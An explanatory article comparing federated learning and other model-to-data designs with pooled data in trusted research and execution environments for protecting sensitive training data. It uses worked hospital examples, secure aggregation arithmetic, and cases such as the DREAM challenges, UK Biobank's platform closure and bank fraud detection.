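# Model-to-data and data-to-model designs for protecting sensitive training data in collaborative machine learning

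## Two ways to train on data held by several parties

Collaborative machine learning trains one model on data that belongs to several organisations or people. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training searches for parameter values that make the formula's predictions fit a set of examples. More examples, and more varied ones, usually give a better model. In medicine, banking and consumer software, the useful examples are often spread across many parties, and privacy law, contracts or commercial caution keep those parties from sharing them. There are two main ways to train on such data. Model-to-data designs send the model to each party's machines and bring back only the results of training. Data-to-model designs gather the data in one protected place and train the model there.

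The United States had more than 2 million new cancer cases in 2025, yet even California, the state with the most, sees only about a tenth of the patients, as Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026) note in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*. For a rare disease, no single hospital may see enough people to train an accurate model. The usual remedy is pooled training, in which everyone's data goes to one place and the model trains on all of it. This is often impractical because the host has to pay for all the computing and storage, the legal agreements take a long time, and the pool becomes a single point of failure for security. Banks that want a shared fraud detector face similar problems. According to *The UK-US Blog Series on Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* from NIST, the US standards agency, many organisations in that position decide not to share their data, so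 nobody builds the model.

In 2025 Dana-Farber and three other US cancer centres announced a shared platform, the Cancer AI Alliance, for training models on their clinical data through federated learning, the best-known model-to-data design. Fred Hutch (2026), another of the four, reported that the alliance was testing eight projects on the platform by March 2026.

### The parties and their roles

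Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, want one model that predicts how many days a patient will stay from a severity score taken at admission. Each hospital is a data holder, a party whose data is used for training. The model builder is the party that wants the trained model and designs the training; it could be a university group, a company or the hospitals themselves. In a model-to-data design, a coordinating server sends the model to the data holders and combines what they return.

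One party often fills several of these roles. Li, Mao and Wu (2022) observe in *Can we share models if sharing data is not an option?* that the server's operator is usually the party that wants the model, though sometimes the data holders want it too. One of the hospitals can also host the server. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a hospital that keeps its records on its own systems generally remains responsible for how others use them, and the server's operator or the research consortium may become jointly responsible. Jacquemin (2026) concludes in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning* that keeping data local redistributes these legal duties among the participants without removing any.

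Whether an arrangement is safe depends on how its participants might misbehave. Security researchers usually start by assuming an honest-but-curious server, which follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn what it can from what it receives. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) explains that this assumption represents an intruder who can store and analyse everything that reaches the server but cannot install new code on it. A malicious server is harder to defend against because it can also tamper with the training. Data holders can be curious or malicious too. For example, a curious hospital might try to reconstruct another hospital's records from the messages it receives. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of attacks on federated learning, covers this threat alongside the threat from the server.

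### One training step, computed both ways

Suppose each hospital holds one record (x, y), where x is the severity score and y is the stay in days. Hospital A has (1, 2), B has (2, 2) and C has (3, 9). The model predicts a stay of wx + b days. The parameters w and b both start at 0, so the model first predicts a stay of zero days for every patient.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which for one record is ½(wx + b − y)², half the squared gap between the prediction and the true value. The gradient is a list of numbers, each measuring how the loss changes as one parameter increases. For b, the number is the gap itself, wx + b − y, and for w it is the gap multiplied by x. A negative number means that raising the parameter slightly would reduce the loss.

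| Hospital | Record (x, y) | Gap | Gradient for w | Gradient for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| B | (2, 2) | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| C | (3, 9) | −9 | −27 | −9 |
| Average | | | −11 | −4.33 |

In pooled training, one central computer holds all three records, computes every row and averages the results. In federated training, the server sends w = 0 and b = 0 to each hospital, each hospital computes its own row and returns its gradients for w and b, and the server averages them. Both methods give average gradients of −11 for w and −4.33 for b. The central computer or server then moves the parameters a small step against the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes 1.1 and b becomes 0.43, and the average loss over the three records falls from 14.8 to 4.7. The next round starts from these values.

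The match does not depend on these numbers. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2017), the Google paper that introduced federated learning, expresses the loss over all the data as an average of the data holders' own losses, weighted by each holder's share of the records. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so the server can rebuild the pooled gradient from the local ones. The weights matter when holders have different numbers of records. If A and B merged into one hospital with two records, it would return an average gradient for w of −3. A plain average of −3 and −27 gives −15, but weights of two thirds and one third give the correct −11.

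This method is called FedSGD, and it matches pooled training exactly only when every data holder takes part and all of them compute their gradients at the same parameter values. If the server picks a random fraction of holders each round, the result matches pooled training on average but not in every round. FedAvg, a variant of FedSGD, reduces communication by having each holder take several training steps before reporting back, but it no longer matches pooled training exactly. A model update is what a holder sends back, which is a gradient in FedSGD and the result of local training in FedAvg.

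Both designs can compute the same result, so the important difference between them is who sees what. In pooled training, the central computer has a record that a patient with severity 3 stayed nine days, while in the federated version the server has the numbers −27 and −9. McMahan and colleagues argue that an update can never contain more information than the data it was computed from and will generally contain much less. But they note that if a phone trains a simple model that counts which words its user types and sends back the gradient, the non-zero entries reveal exactly which words the user typed.

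NIST's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* describes how researchers have reconstructed nearly perfect copies of training images from model updates. Li and colleagues go too far when they write that it is infeasible to infer the raw data from a model trained on it, and they concede later in their article that reverse attacks on models pose a risk.

### From copies of the data to travelling models

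Sending gradients is one of several ways to let someone learn from data they do not own. *Bringing Code to Data* (Suver, Thorogood and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways for a data steward, the institution in charge of a health dataset, to give researchers access to it.

In the traditional approach, copy-and-download, the steward sends copies of the data to researchers, who analyse them on their own computers with whatever methods they like. The steward pays nothing for computing but loses control of the data. Many users in many countries may end up with copies, with little beyond a contract to restrain them, and the data is difficult to recall.

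In a researcher-to-data arrangement, the data stays where it is and researchers log in to a secure, audited computing environment, often called a trusted research environment in health research. They may be able to look at individual records, but only results can leave. The US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, offers such an environment for research on its claims data. The data steward can monitor researchers' work and easily withdraw the data, but still has to trust them to some degree because they can see the records.

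In a model-to-data design, researchers submit code, and the steward runs it on data they never see and returns the output. Entrants in the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, a public competition, worked this way on more than 640,000 mammography images from over 86,000 people. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, South Korea used the same approach to let researchers worldwide analyze health records. Researchers have less freedom than in the other two arrangements and must show their code to the steward, who must prepare the data and run the analyses. The United Nations (2023) guide to privacy technology for statistical offices warns that data holders may lack the computing power or expertise to do this, and that analysts may not want to reveal their methods.

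Suver and colleagues mostly consider a single dataset under a single steward. The three hospitals must first decide whether to pool their records. If they do, they can still choose any of the three forms of access to the pool, but each hospital gives up local control and has to trust whoever hosts it. A trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware-isolated computing meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's operator, can reduce the trust required. If the hospitals do not pool their records, the same code can run at each one in turn, and a server can combine the results. This is called federated analysis when it is done once to compute a statistic, and federated learning when it is repeated over many rounds, with an improved model sent out each time.

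In 2020 Suver and colleagues called such federated systems largely theoretical in health care. The cancer centres' platform has since made that judgement out of date, and consumer software was already further along. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reported that Google was using federated learning extensively in its phone keyboard. The paper distinguishes cross-silo from cross-device training. Cross-silo training joins roughly 2 to 100 organisations whose machines are almost always available, as in the hospitals' case. Cross-device training draws on as many as ten billion phones or other devices, of which perhaps 50 to 5,000 take part in a given round, and at least 5% of those typically drop out partway.

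The term "federated learning" has since broadened to include designs that move data. Avent and colleagues' 2019 definition requires that raw data stay with its holder and never be "exchanged or transferred". Five years later Daly, Eichner and colleagues, also at Google, proposed a definition without this condition. It requires that data holders keep full control over their data, over which computations may use it, and over how those computations anonymise the results. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google then built on this basis. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it to Google's servers, where TEEs can decrypt it only for programs that Google has already published in a public log. Google calls this federated learning, although it does not meet the 2019 definition, so data holders can no longer tell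 from the term alone whether their records will stay on their own devices or servers.

### What the computation exposes and what the result reveals

Two kinds of privacy matter in all of these arrangements. Input privacy limits who can see the data, or traces of it, while the computation runs. Output privacy limits what somebody can work out about individual people from the final result. Avent and colleagues describe the same distinction as how a result is computed versus what is computed.

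*How can PETs help with data protection compliance*, from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets a demanding standard for input privacy. The party doing the processing must not be able to see the personal information, see intermediate values that nobody has specifically chosen to share, or deduce the inputs from side effects such as timing and power use. Basic federated learning may not meet this standard, because a gradient is an intermediate value and it is open to argument whether a hospital has "chosen to share" it in the sense the ICO intends. The ICO says that trusted execution environments provide input privacy, but it says only that federated learning can be combined with other techniques that do. One such technique is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of many updates.

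The table below shows who sees what during training for the three hospitals, assuming that the model builder, the operator of the central computer and the hospitals are separate parties and that the hardware and cryptography work as intended. A model builder who also runs the central computer sees everything listed in both columns.

| Arrangement | Operator of the central computer | Model builder | Other hospitals |
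|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-and-download | No central computer | Every record, to keep | Nothing |
| Pooled data, researcher-to-data | Every record | Every record on screen; can take away only results | Nothing |
| Pooled data, model-to-data | Every record and the builder's code | Results only | Nothing |
| Pooled data in a TEE | Encrypted records | Results that the approved code releases | Nothing |
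| Federated learning | Each hospital's update, every round | The shared model | The shared model, every round |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | The sum of the updates, every round | The shared model | The shared model, every round |

The last column shows a privacy weakness in federated learning, which is usually seen as the private option. In the pooled arrangements, the other hospitals see nothing until the end. In federated learning, every participant receives the model as it develops, and the changes in the model carry information. If the first step is repeated with secure aggregation, the server never sees C's update, but all three hospitals still receive the new values, w = 1.1 and b = 0.43. Anyone who knows the step size was 0.1 can work out that the average gradient for w was −11 and the sum was −33. If A and B share their own gradients, −2 and −4, they can subtract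 them from the sum to get exactly C's contribution, −27, even though secure aggregation worked correctly. With hundreds of participants, the same subtraction would require nearly all of them to collude.

Where training takes place has little effect on what the finished model reveals. If pooled and federated training produce the same w and b, someone who receives only those two numbers learns the same amount from either. Large models can leak a good deal this way because they tend to memorise some of their training examples. NIST describes attacks that extracted training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and training images from a finished image classifier, without access to the training process. ICO warns that federated learning does not stop personal information from leaking through the output. The standard defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much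 one person's data can change what is released. Model builders can apply it in either family of designs.

A system can therefore keep records private during training but expose them through the finished model, or the reverse. A TEE could train on the hospitals' pooled records without its operator seeing them, but the published model could still have memorised some. A central server could add enough noise to protect every patient from the model's users, but its administrator could read the records.

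## The case for sending the model to the data holders

A hospital that copies its records into a shared pool can later ask the host to delete them, but it has no good way to check that no copies remain. People who favour sending the model to the data want to avoid this problem by letting each data holder keep its own records, decide which computations may run on them, and stop taking part at any time.

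An institution that hands out copies of health records has to decide whether each recipient is trustworthy and guess how somebody might re-identify the patients years later. Suver and colleagues point out that if the institution instead keeps the records and runs other people's code on them, it can keep the data secure without making either judgement. They add that patients may find it easier to withdraw their records when only one copy exists.

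Sending the model can also allow training on data that cannot be pooled. Finland requires researchers to process health care data in a secure data centre inside the country, and the EU restricts transfers of personal data to non-EU countries. Suver and colleagues argue that the results of a computation can cross such borders even when the records cannot. This argument is weaker for federated learning than for a simple statistic, because legal reviewers cited by Jacquemin think model updates will often still count as personal data under EU law. Ellrott and colleagues, in their 2026 advice on federated learning, also expect some institutions to contribute data they would otherwise withhold for competitive reasons.

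Supporters also argue that keeping records at each hospital limits a breach to that hospital's data, whereas a breach of a pool exposes everyone's. McMahan and colleagues made a similar case for phones, whose keyboards handle passwords and private messages. If the typed text never leaves the phone, an attacker cannot get it from a data centre and has to attack the phone itself. They also recommend that the server discard each update after using it, and note that the server does not need to know who sent it.

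### Running outsiders' code on hidden data

The simplest version has one data holder and no averaging. An outside team writes a program that trains or tests a model, then sends the program to the holder in a container, a file that bundles it with all the software it needs. Justin Guinney and Julio Saez-Rodriguez discussed this way of sharing confidential data in a 2018 article in *Nature Biotechnology*. The DREAM Challenges, a series of biomedical prediction competitions, have used it repeatedly.

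For the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, the health provider Kaiser Permanente Washington supplied 144,231 screening examinations from 85,580 women. The data providers did not allow participants to download or view the images. *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud* (Ellrott, Buchanan and colleagues, 2019) describes how teams could instead submit three containers, one to prepare the images, one to train a model and one to make predictions, which the organisers ran on protected cloud machines. Teams got back accuracy scores and logs of their programs' messages. Because a program could leak patient data through its log, the organisers limited the logs' size and checked them before release.

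Schaffter, Buist and colleagues (2020) report in *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* that the competition drew 126 teams from 44 countries. When set to catch the same share of cancers as the radiologists (85.9%), the best model correctly cleared 66.3% of the women without cancer, compared with 90.5% for the radiologists. Combining the eight top models with the radiologist's verdict cleared 92%. The organisers then ran the top 20 models on 166,578 examinations from Sweden, which no team had trained on, and the models finished in nearly the same order. The organisers didn't need to ask the teams for anything because they already had the programs.

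Hiding the images prevented teams from marking where the tumours were, and the labels provided gave only cancer or no cancer for each examination. Teams that trained on outside images with marked tumours did significantly better.

The images also moved to clouds that IBM and Amazon had donated, where the organisers kept them behind a firewall, so Kaiser Permanente still had to trust others with its records. A later challenge on health records came closer to the ideal. Teams had to predict which University of Washington patients would die within 180 days of their last visit. According to *Evaluation of crowdsourced mortality prediction models as a framework*, published in 2024, 345 people registered and formed 25 teams from 10 countries. The university trained the models in its own secure environment, cut off from the internet, and returned two accuracy scores for each. It withheld the logs,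 the parameters and the trained models. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.947, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A data holder can also keep testing models as new patients arrive. *A Continuously Benchmarked and Crowdsourced Challenge for Rapid Development and Evaluation* describes the university's COVID-19 challenge, in which staff updated the hidden records every two to five weeks.

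Teams still need data to write their code against, so organisers often give them synthetic data. *The PEGS DREAM Challenge* (Akhtari, Falk and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict high cholesterol from genes, surveys and home addresses. The synthetic data had the same structure and size as the real data but did not preserve the correlations between its tables, so teams could not learn from it how survey answers relate to genetic results. They had to rely on their models' scores on the real records. The best entry still reached an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.736 for a benchmark that used genes alone.

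### How federated averaging works

Federated learning extends this to many data holders at once. McMahan and colleagues' method, FedAvg, works in rounds.

1. The server chooses starting values for the model's parameters.
2. It picks a random fraction of the data holders and sends them the current parameters.
3. Each chosen holder divides its records into batches and takes one training step per batch, going through all its records a set number of times.
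4. Each holder returns its new parameters.
5. The server averages them, giving more weight to holders with more records, and starts the next round from step 2.

If holder k has nₖ records and returns the parameters wₖ, and the holders have n records between them, the averaging step is

w_new = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (nₖ/n)·wₖ

A holder with 600 records that uses batches of 50 and goes through its data 20 times takes 240 training steps before it reports back. If every holder treats all its records as one batch and goes through them once, each takes a single step, and FedAvg becomes FedSGD. The holders can then return either gradients or updated parameters, because the server ends up with the same model.

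The result changes when each hospital takes more than one local step. Suppose hospitals A, B and C from the earlier example start again at w = 0 and b = 0 with a step size of 0.1, but each takes two steps on its own record before replying.

| Hospital | w and b after one step | w and b after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.36, 0.36 |
| B | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3 |
| C | 2.7, 0.9 | 2.7, 0.9 |
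| Average | 1.1, 0.43 | 1.22, 0.52 |

After one step, the average equals the FedSGD result, which is also the pooled result. C's model then stops changing, because with w = 2.7 and b = 0.9 it predicts exactly nine days for C's one patient, which makes its second gradient zero. Two steps of pooled training would give w = 1.6 and b = 0.60, because the pooled model still underestimates C's patient by more than five days after the first step, and the second step corrects for this further.

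One round of FedAvg with two local steps reduces the average loss to 4.0, compared with 4.7 for one round of FedSGD and 2.7 for two steps of pooled training. In this example, the extra local step reduces the loss further without another exchange of messages, but by less than a second pooled step would. McMahan and colleagues accepted the smaller reduction because phones compute quickly and upload slowly. In their experiments, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than training that synchronises after every step.

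Averaging two good neural networks can produce an arbitrarily bad model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. The average performed badly when the models started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. This is why the server sends every data holder the same model at the start of each round.

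### A few institutions or millions of phones

The algorithm is the same for hospitals and phones, but the practical problems differ. A phone typically takes part only while charging on unmetered wi-fi, and it may join just a few rounds a day. It holds one person's data, which does not represent the population. A phone's availability can also depend on the data it holds. McMahan and colleagues give the example of American and British English speakers, who plug in their phones at different times, so a round held at one hour could include mostly phones from one group.

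Hospitals are few, known by name and nearly always online, so the server can include all of them in every round. But a hospital pays for the computing when an outside group trains a model on its machines, and Ellrott and colleagues (2026) warn that too many scheduled jobs could run up cloud bills large enough to act like an attack on the hospital. They recommend usage limits or a way to charge the costs back. Before training starts, the hospitals also need to agree on who owns the model, how to report a privacy breach, and what obligations a hospital still has to the others after it leaves. Suver and colleagues suspect that such governance works less well as more members join, which could limit these networks to a few parties that trust one another.

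Split learning and swarm learning are closely related to federated learning. In split learning, the data holder and the server each keep part of a neural network. The holder runs its records through the first layers and sends the intermediate outputs to the server, which runs the remaining layers and returns the gradient that the holder needs to adjust its own part. This lets a hospital help train a model too large for its own machines, but the hospital sends out values computed from each individual record. In swarm learning, participants train locally, as in federated learning, but there is no permanent coordinating server. They join through a shared digital ledger, and in each round the software picks one of them to merge everyone's parameters.

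### Hiding each update inside a sum

Secure aggregation reveals to the server only the sum of the hospitals' updates. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server sums the masked updates.

In the first training step, the gradients for w were −2, −4 and −27. Suppose A and B agree on the mask 10, A and C on −5, and B and C on 7. In each pair, the hospital that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask.

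| Hospital | Gradient for w | Calculation | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −2 + 10 + (−5) | 3 |
| B | −4 | −4 − 10 + 7 | −7 |
| C | −27 | −27 − (−5) − 7 | −29 |
| Sum | −33 | | −33 |

The server computes the sum, −33, and divides by three to get the average, −11. It cannot tell from the masked value 3 that A's gradient was −2. With masks this small, it could still make a rough guess, since −29 is close to −27. Real protocols prevent this by drawing masks from a huge range and using arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that every masked value is equally likely whatever the true value is. A model with a million parameters needs a million masks per pair, so each pair agrees on one short secret, which both members expand into the same long list of random-looking numbers.

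Suppose C's connection fails after the hospitals have agreed on their masks. The server adds 3 and −7 to get −4, but the true sum for A and B is −6. The error of 2 comes from the masks they shared with C, −5 and 7, which C's masks would have cancelled. To allow for such failures, each hospital splits its secret into pieces at the start and gives one to each of the others. One piece reveals nothing about the secret, but enough of them can rebuild it. When C disappears, A and B send the server their pieces of C's secret, and the server uses them to work out the leftover masks and remove them.

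This repair creates a new risk if C was only slow. When its −29 arrives a minute later, the server already has C's masks and can recover −27. The standard solution is for every hospital to add a second, private mask to its update and share pieces of that mask as well. The other hospitals then reveal the masks a hospital shared with its partners if it dropped out, or its private mask if it reported. They never reveal both for the same hospital, so a late message stays unreadable.

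Pairwise masks work well for three hospitals, but a training round with 1,000 phones has 499,500 pairs. *DisAgg* (2026) surveys attempts to reduce this work, including Flamingo and FastSecAgg. Flamingo reuses the same setup over many training rounds and has a small group of participants help the server remove the masks. FastSecAgg splits secrets with less computation, but it tolerates fewer dropouts and gives weaker privacy.

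### Protocols that need one message from each phone

Google has run two generations of secure aggregation at large scale. Gascón and Raykova (2026) write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that the use of these systems was limited because phones had to stay online through several rounds of messages. Newer protocols let a phone send one message and disconnect.

They can do this because no phone's mask depends on another phone. In a simplified version, A, B and C add private keys of 40, 15 and 8 to their gradients and send 38, 11 and −19. The server adds these to get 30. A committee of participants holds pieces of every key and reveals only the total of the keys, 63, so the server can calculate the sum of the gradients, 30 − 63 = −33. If C drops out before sending anything, the server has 49, the committee reveals 55 for A and B, and the answer is −6, without anyone having to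 repair C's masks. The real protocols use encryption in which adding up the coded messages also adds up the keys, and no committee member holds a complete key.

In Willow, which Bell-Clark and colleagues proposed in 2024, ordinary participants send one message and a fixed committee does the rest. According to *DisAgg*, that committee needs two rounds of setup and two of decryption, and a separate committee checks the results. The rival protocol in *OPA* (2024) has no setup, and its committee members also send only one message per round. It includes a way to check that a hidden update is valid, which ordinary secure aggregation lacks.

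Google announced its own one-message protocol in May 2026. Committees of phones help the server decrypt the total, which already includes differential privacy noise, and each phone serves only occasionally. The server's part runs inside a trusted execution environment, so phones can check that it is running the published code. If the hardware's protection fails, the encryption still hides each phone's contribution. Google plans to use the protocol first for statistics rather than model training, to measure how well the classifiers in SafetyCore, an Android service that protects users from unwanted content, work on real phones. Gascón and Raykova hope to extend it to other kinds of computation.

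A malicious server can still isolate one phone's update by filling the rest of the round with fake phones and subtracting what they sent.

### Where organisations use it

Phone software, including Google's keyboard, has used this approach the longest. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes a related method for computing statistics, in use since 2020. Phones send narrowly focused messages, which the server combines immediately. Google has since moved training for some tasks to its own servers, using encrypted data.

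Hospital networks such as the Cancer AI Alliance are at an earlier stage. Jacquemin describes another approach, the Personal Health Train, in which hospitals set up "data stations" and a training program travels between them. This resembles the packaged-code challenges, but with several data holders. The European Health Data Space, the EU's project for exchanging health records across borders, is testing a federated model for both patient care and research.

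Banks have the clearest commercial motive, since each sees only some kinds of fraud and none wants to show its customers' transactions to a competitor. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) reports that Google Cloud and SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, used federated learning to develop an anti-fraud system for cross-border payments. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) gives far more detail about an experiment by NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, Bank of New York, Royal Bank of Canada and the security company DeepTempo.

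One study simulated five banks with 200,000 artificial transactions each, about one in 200 of them fraudulent, and gave each bank a different mix of fraud types. FedAvg trained a small neural network across the banks, and its accuracy settled within three to five rounds. The shared model performed nearly as well as one trained on pooled data and far better than one a bank could train alone. Most of the gain over training alone came from detecting types of fraud that a bank had never seen in its own records.

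This is a proof of concept. The researchers generated the fraud from fixed rules, while real criminals change their methods once a bank starts to catch them. The simulated banks were also all the same size. Roth and colleagues want to run the model silently alongside existing systems on real transactions before anyone relies on it. They also assumed that every bank behaved honestly, and they suggest secure aggregation to address this. Secure aggregation alone would not help much and could make things worse, because it hides each bank's update from the server, which makes a deliberately harmful update harder to catch. Checks on hidden updates, like those in *OPA*, are closer to what they need.

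### What supporters concede

Many of the sharpest criticisms of model-to-data come from people who recommend it. Suver and colleagues think institutions should use it only where necessary, alongside other ways of sharing data. The data holder does most of the work and bears most of the cost, while outsiders get most of the direct benefit. In 2020, the first economic evaluation of federated data systems found their return on investment unclear.

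The right to stop at any time also creates problems for the rest of the network. If one hospital leaves, nobody can repeat the earlier studies exactly, and the shared model has already learned from that hospital's records. Ellrott and colleagues (2026) advise networks to plan for this before training begins, by deciding what will trigger the removal of a hospital's or patient's influence and by testing that they can return to an earlier version of the model.

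Federated learning can fail where it is most needed. Rare diseases are a main reason for hospitals to collaborate, but if each hospital has only one or two patients with a condition, their records are never combined for training. Equipment and record-keeping also vary between hospitals, and the differences are hard to detect when nobody can look at all the data. Adding hospitals may therefore not improve the model.

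The security argument is stronger for phones than for hospitals. A hospital that joins a network has to open a connection to the outside and run other people's code, often as an exception to its own security rules. Ellrott and colleagues say this gives attackers more ways in. Suver and colleagues suggest giving the code read-only access to the data and no network connection while it runs. That works for a one-off container, and the University of Washington ran its containers without a network connection. A federated network can isolate the training program in the same way, but some part of its system has to exchange updates with the server in every round.

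Even when records stay in place, the updates and the finished model can leak information about them. Jacquemin cites recent reviews suggesting that federated learning may protect patients well enough for medical research only when combined with both differential privacy and cryptography that hides individual contributions. McMahan and colleagues wrote in their original paper that users still have to place some trust in the server.

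The design also doesn't settle whether patients agree to the research. Suver and colleagues point out that patients care who uses their data and for what purpose, even if nobody outside the hospital sees a record. A hospital that no longer has to release data may find it easier to skip the question of consent, so Suver and colleagues want it to take on the ethical review that the researcher's institution would normally do.

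## The case for bringing the data to a protected central place

A federated network of thirty hospitals relies on thirty computing teams. Each team has to secure its machines, put its records into the agreed format, install the training software and keep it running until training ends. Supporters of pooling would rather give this work to one well-equipped host. Even Suver and colleagues, who think hospitals should sometimes run outsiders' code on hidden data, say the work takes a rare combination of skills in data governance, computing and analysis.

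A single host has one system to defend and one log of who opened which records, so an auditor has only one place to look. The host can also pay for a security team that a small clinic could not afford. Once the records have arrived, training no longer depends on the hospitals' machines, so the model builder can carry on if hospital C's server fails in the second week. The builder can also try another kind of model or repeat an old analysis without asking every hospital to take part again.

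Pooling also lets people look at the data. Suppose hospital B records stays in hours, so its patient's two-day stay arrives as 48. An analyst who sees stays of 2, 48 and 9 will probably ask what happened and correct the entry. In federated learning, the server gets B's gradient for w, which is −96 instead of −4. That number looks odd, but it could also mean that B treats very sick patients. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the total, −125, so the people running it can't tell which hospital to ask. Suver and colleagues point out that outside users of hidden data cannot clean or check it, so the institution that holds it must do all of that work. They add that preparing data is often the most taxing part of data science.

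In a model-to-data design, the data holder's hardware also limits the size of the model. A phone, or a hospital with one modest server, can compute gradients only for a model that fits on its own machine. When the data is pooled centrally, the size of the model no longer depends on the least-equipped participant's hardware.

The hospitals still have to trust the host. Suver and colleagues suggest using an honest broker, an independent organisation contracted to manage access on the hospitals' behalf. Hosts can also earn trust by supervising all users or using hardware that prevents even their own staff from reading the data.

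### How a trusted research environment works

The host of a trusted research environment has to decide whom to let in and which results may leave. Many hosts use a framework called the Five Safes, in which they check whether the project is a proper use of the data, whether the researchers are trustworthy, whether the records still identify anyone, whether the computing environment prevents misuse, and whether the results could identify someone.

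The hardest question in practice is whether results are safe to release. Suppose a researcher studying the three hospitals wants to take away a table of average stays by severity score. If only one patient has a score of 3, the nine-day average in that row is that patient's length of stay. A checker would remove the row or merge it with a neighbouring group. A trained neural network is harder to judge, because nobody can tell from reading a million parameters whether the model has memorised a patient's data.

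UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on about 500,000 volunteers, moved to this arrangement in stages, according to a report from its oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026). From 2012, approved researchers downloaded data without names or other direct identifiers and signed an agreement to delete it when their project ended. In 2020, UK Biobank added a cloud platform for work on whole-genome data, which is very large. In mid-2024, it made the platform the default for nearly everyone.

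Rules and technical controls restricted downloads of individual records from UK Biobank's platform, but researchers could download their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records. In 2025, UK Biobank agreed with the government and the National Health Service to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it could check the files leaving it. In April 2026, it learned that somebody was offering participants' records for sale on a Chinese shopping site, and it closed the platform.

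*UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), a notice from UK Biobank's chief executive, set out a phased reopening. At first, researchers would not be able to download any results. Staff would then check a limited number of requests by hand, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. Researchers and institutions would get access only if they had completed their training and annual reports and deleted the data from finished projects. *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a University of Manchester notice, announces an update on the staged reopening at a researchers' meeting on 16 December.

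Checking requests to take results out of a trusted research environment is slow. In a tender notice for an automated system, UK Biobank (2026) explains that these environments have so far employed people to review each request. When UK Biobank closed its platform, it had to notify 28,582 researchers.

The oversight committee expects that, once the checks are running, an incident like the one in April "should no longer be possible". That is optimistic, because a determined insider could still photograph a screen or hide records in a file that looks like an ordinary result. But the checks make copying half a million records much harder. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, one expert called blocking downloads of individual records the most important change, because the old system had relied on trust. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that approving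 researchers at the start isn't enough, and that secure environments and access logs protect people only if institutions remain accountable for how researchers use the data afterwards.

The EU has written a similar design into law. The European Health Data Space regulation, which entered into force in March 2025, lets researchers apply for permits to reuse health records from across the EU. The public bodies that grant the permits may give access only through a secure processing environment, the regulation's term for a trusted research environment. Only the people on the permit may enter, each with a unique identity, and they may see only the data it covers. The environment must log what they do, and its operator must keep the access logs for at least a year. Users may download only non-personal data, such as anonymised statistics, so they can take out a model trained on patient records only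 if it counts as non-personal. Most of the rules on reusing records for research start to apply in March 2029.

### What a trusted execution environment isolates

Rules and output checks don't stop the host's own administrators from reading the records. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read the memory of any running program. A trusted execution environment prevents this by having the processor encrypt the protected program's memory, so an administrator who copies it gets unreadable data.

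Google Research explains that the hardware in the AMD version prevents administrators from seeing the program's internal state or making it run incorrectly, and that each chip has its own cryptographic identity, which it can use to report exactly what software it is running.

The protection covers the contents of memory but not everything the operator can observe. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe a Google system that relies on this hardware. They note that it does not yet hide the length of the encrypted data, how long a program takes, or the order in which it reads memory, and an operator could learn something from any of these. They also assume that the chip maker and the company running the service are independent and do not collude.

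A trusted execution environment also does not check whether a program is safe, so it would run one that publishes every patient's record. Data holders therefore need to know which program is inside before they let it read any data, and they can use remote attestation to find out.

### Releasing a key only to known code

Suppose the three hospitals want to train on pooled records without letting the host read them. They would take the following steps, simplified here.

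1. The hospitals read the source code of the training program and agree that it releases only the final w and b. They compute the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters any part of the program.
2. Each hospital encrypts its records with its own secret key and uploads them to the host.
3. The host starts the program in a trusted execution environment. The program creates a pair of keys, a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private key that never leaves the protected memory.
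4. The processor produces a report containing the hashes of the software it has loaded and of the new public key, and signs it with a key tied to the chip.
5. Each hospital checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the reported hashes with the ones it expects.
6. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts its secret key with the program's public key and sends it. The host passes the message on but cannot open it. The program decrypts the secret key, then the records, and trains the model.

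If the host adds a line of code that saves the records to disk, the hash changes and the hospitals don't release their keys. The signed report must include the public key, because otherwise the host could substitute its own and read the hospitals' reply.

This gives the hospitals good evidence of which program is running, but someone still has to read the code closely enough to understand what it does. It also removes one of the main advantages of pooling. Analysts can't see the records inside the hardware, so they can't notice hospital B's 48-hour error, and the program needs a rule to catch it, such as rejecting unlikely lengths of stay.

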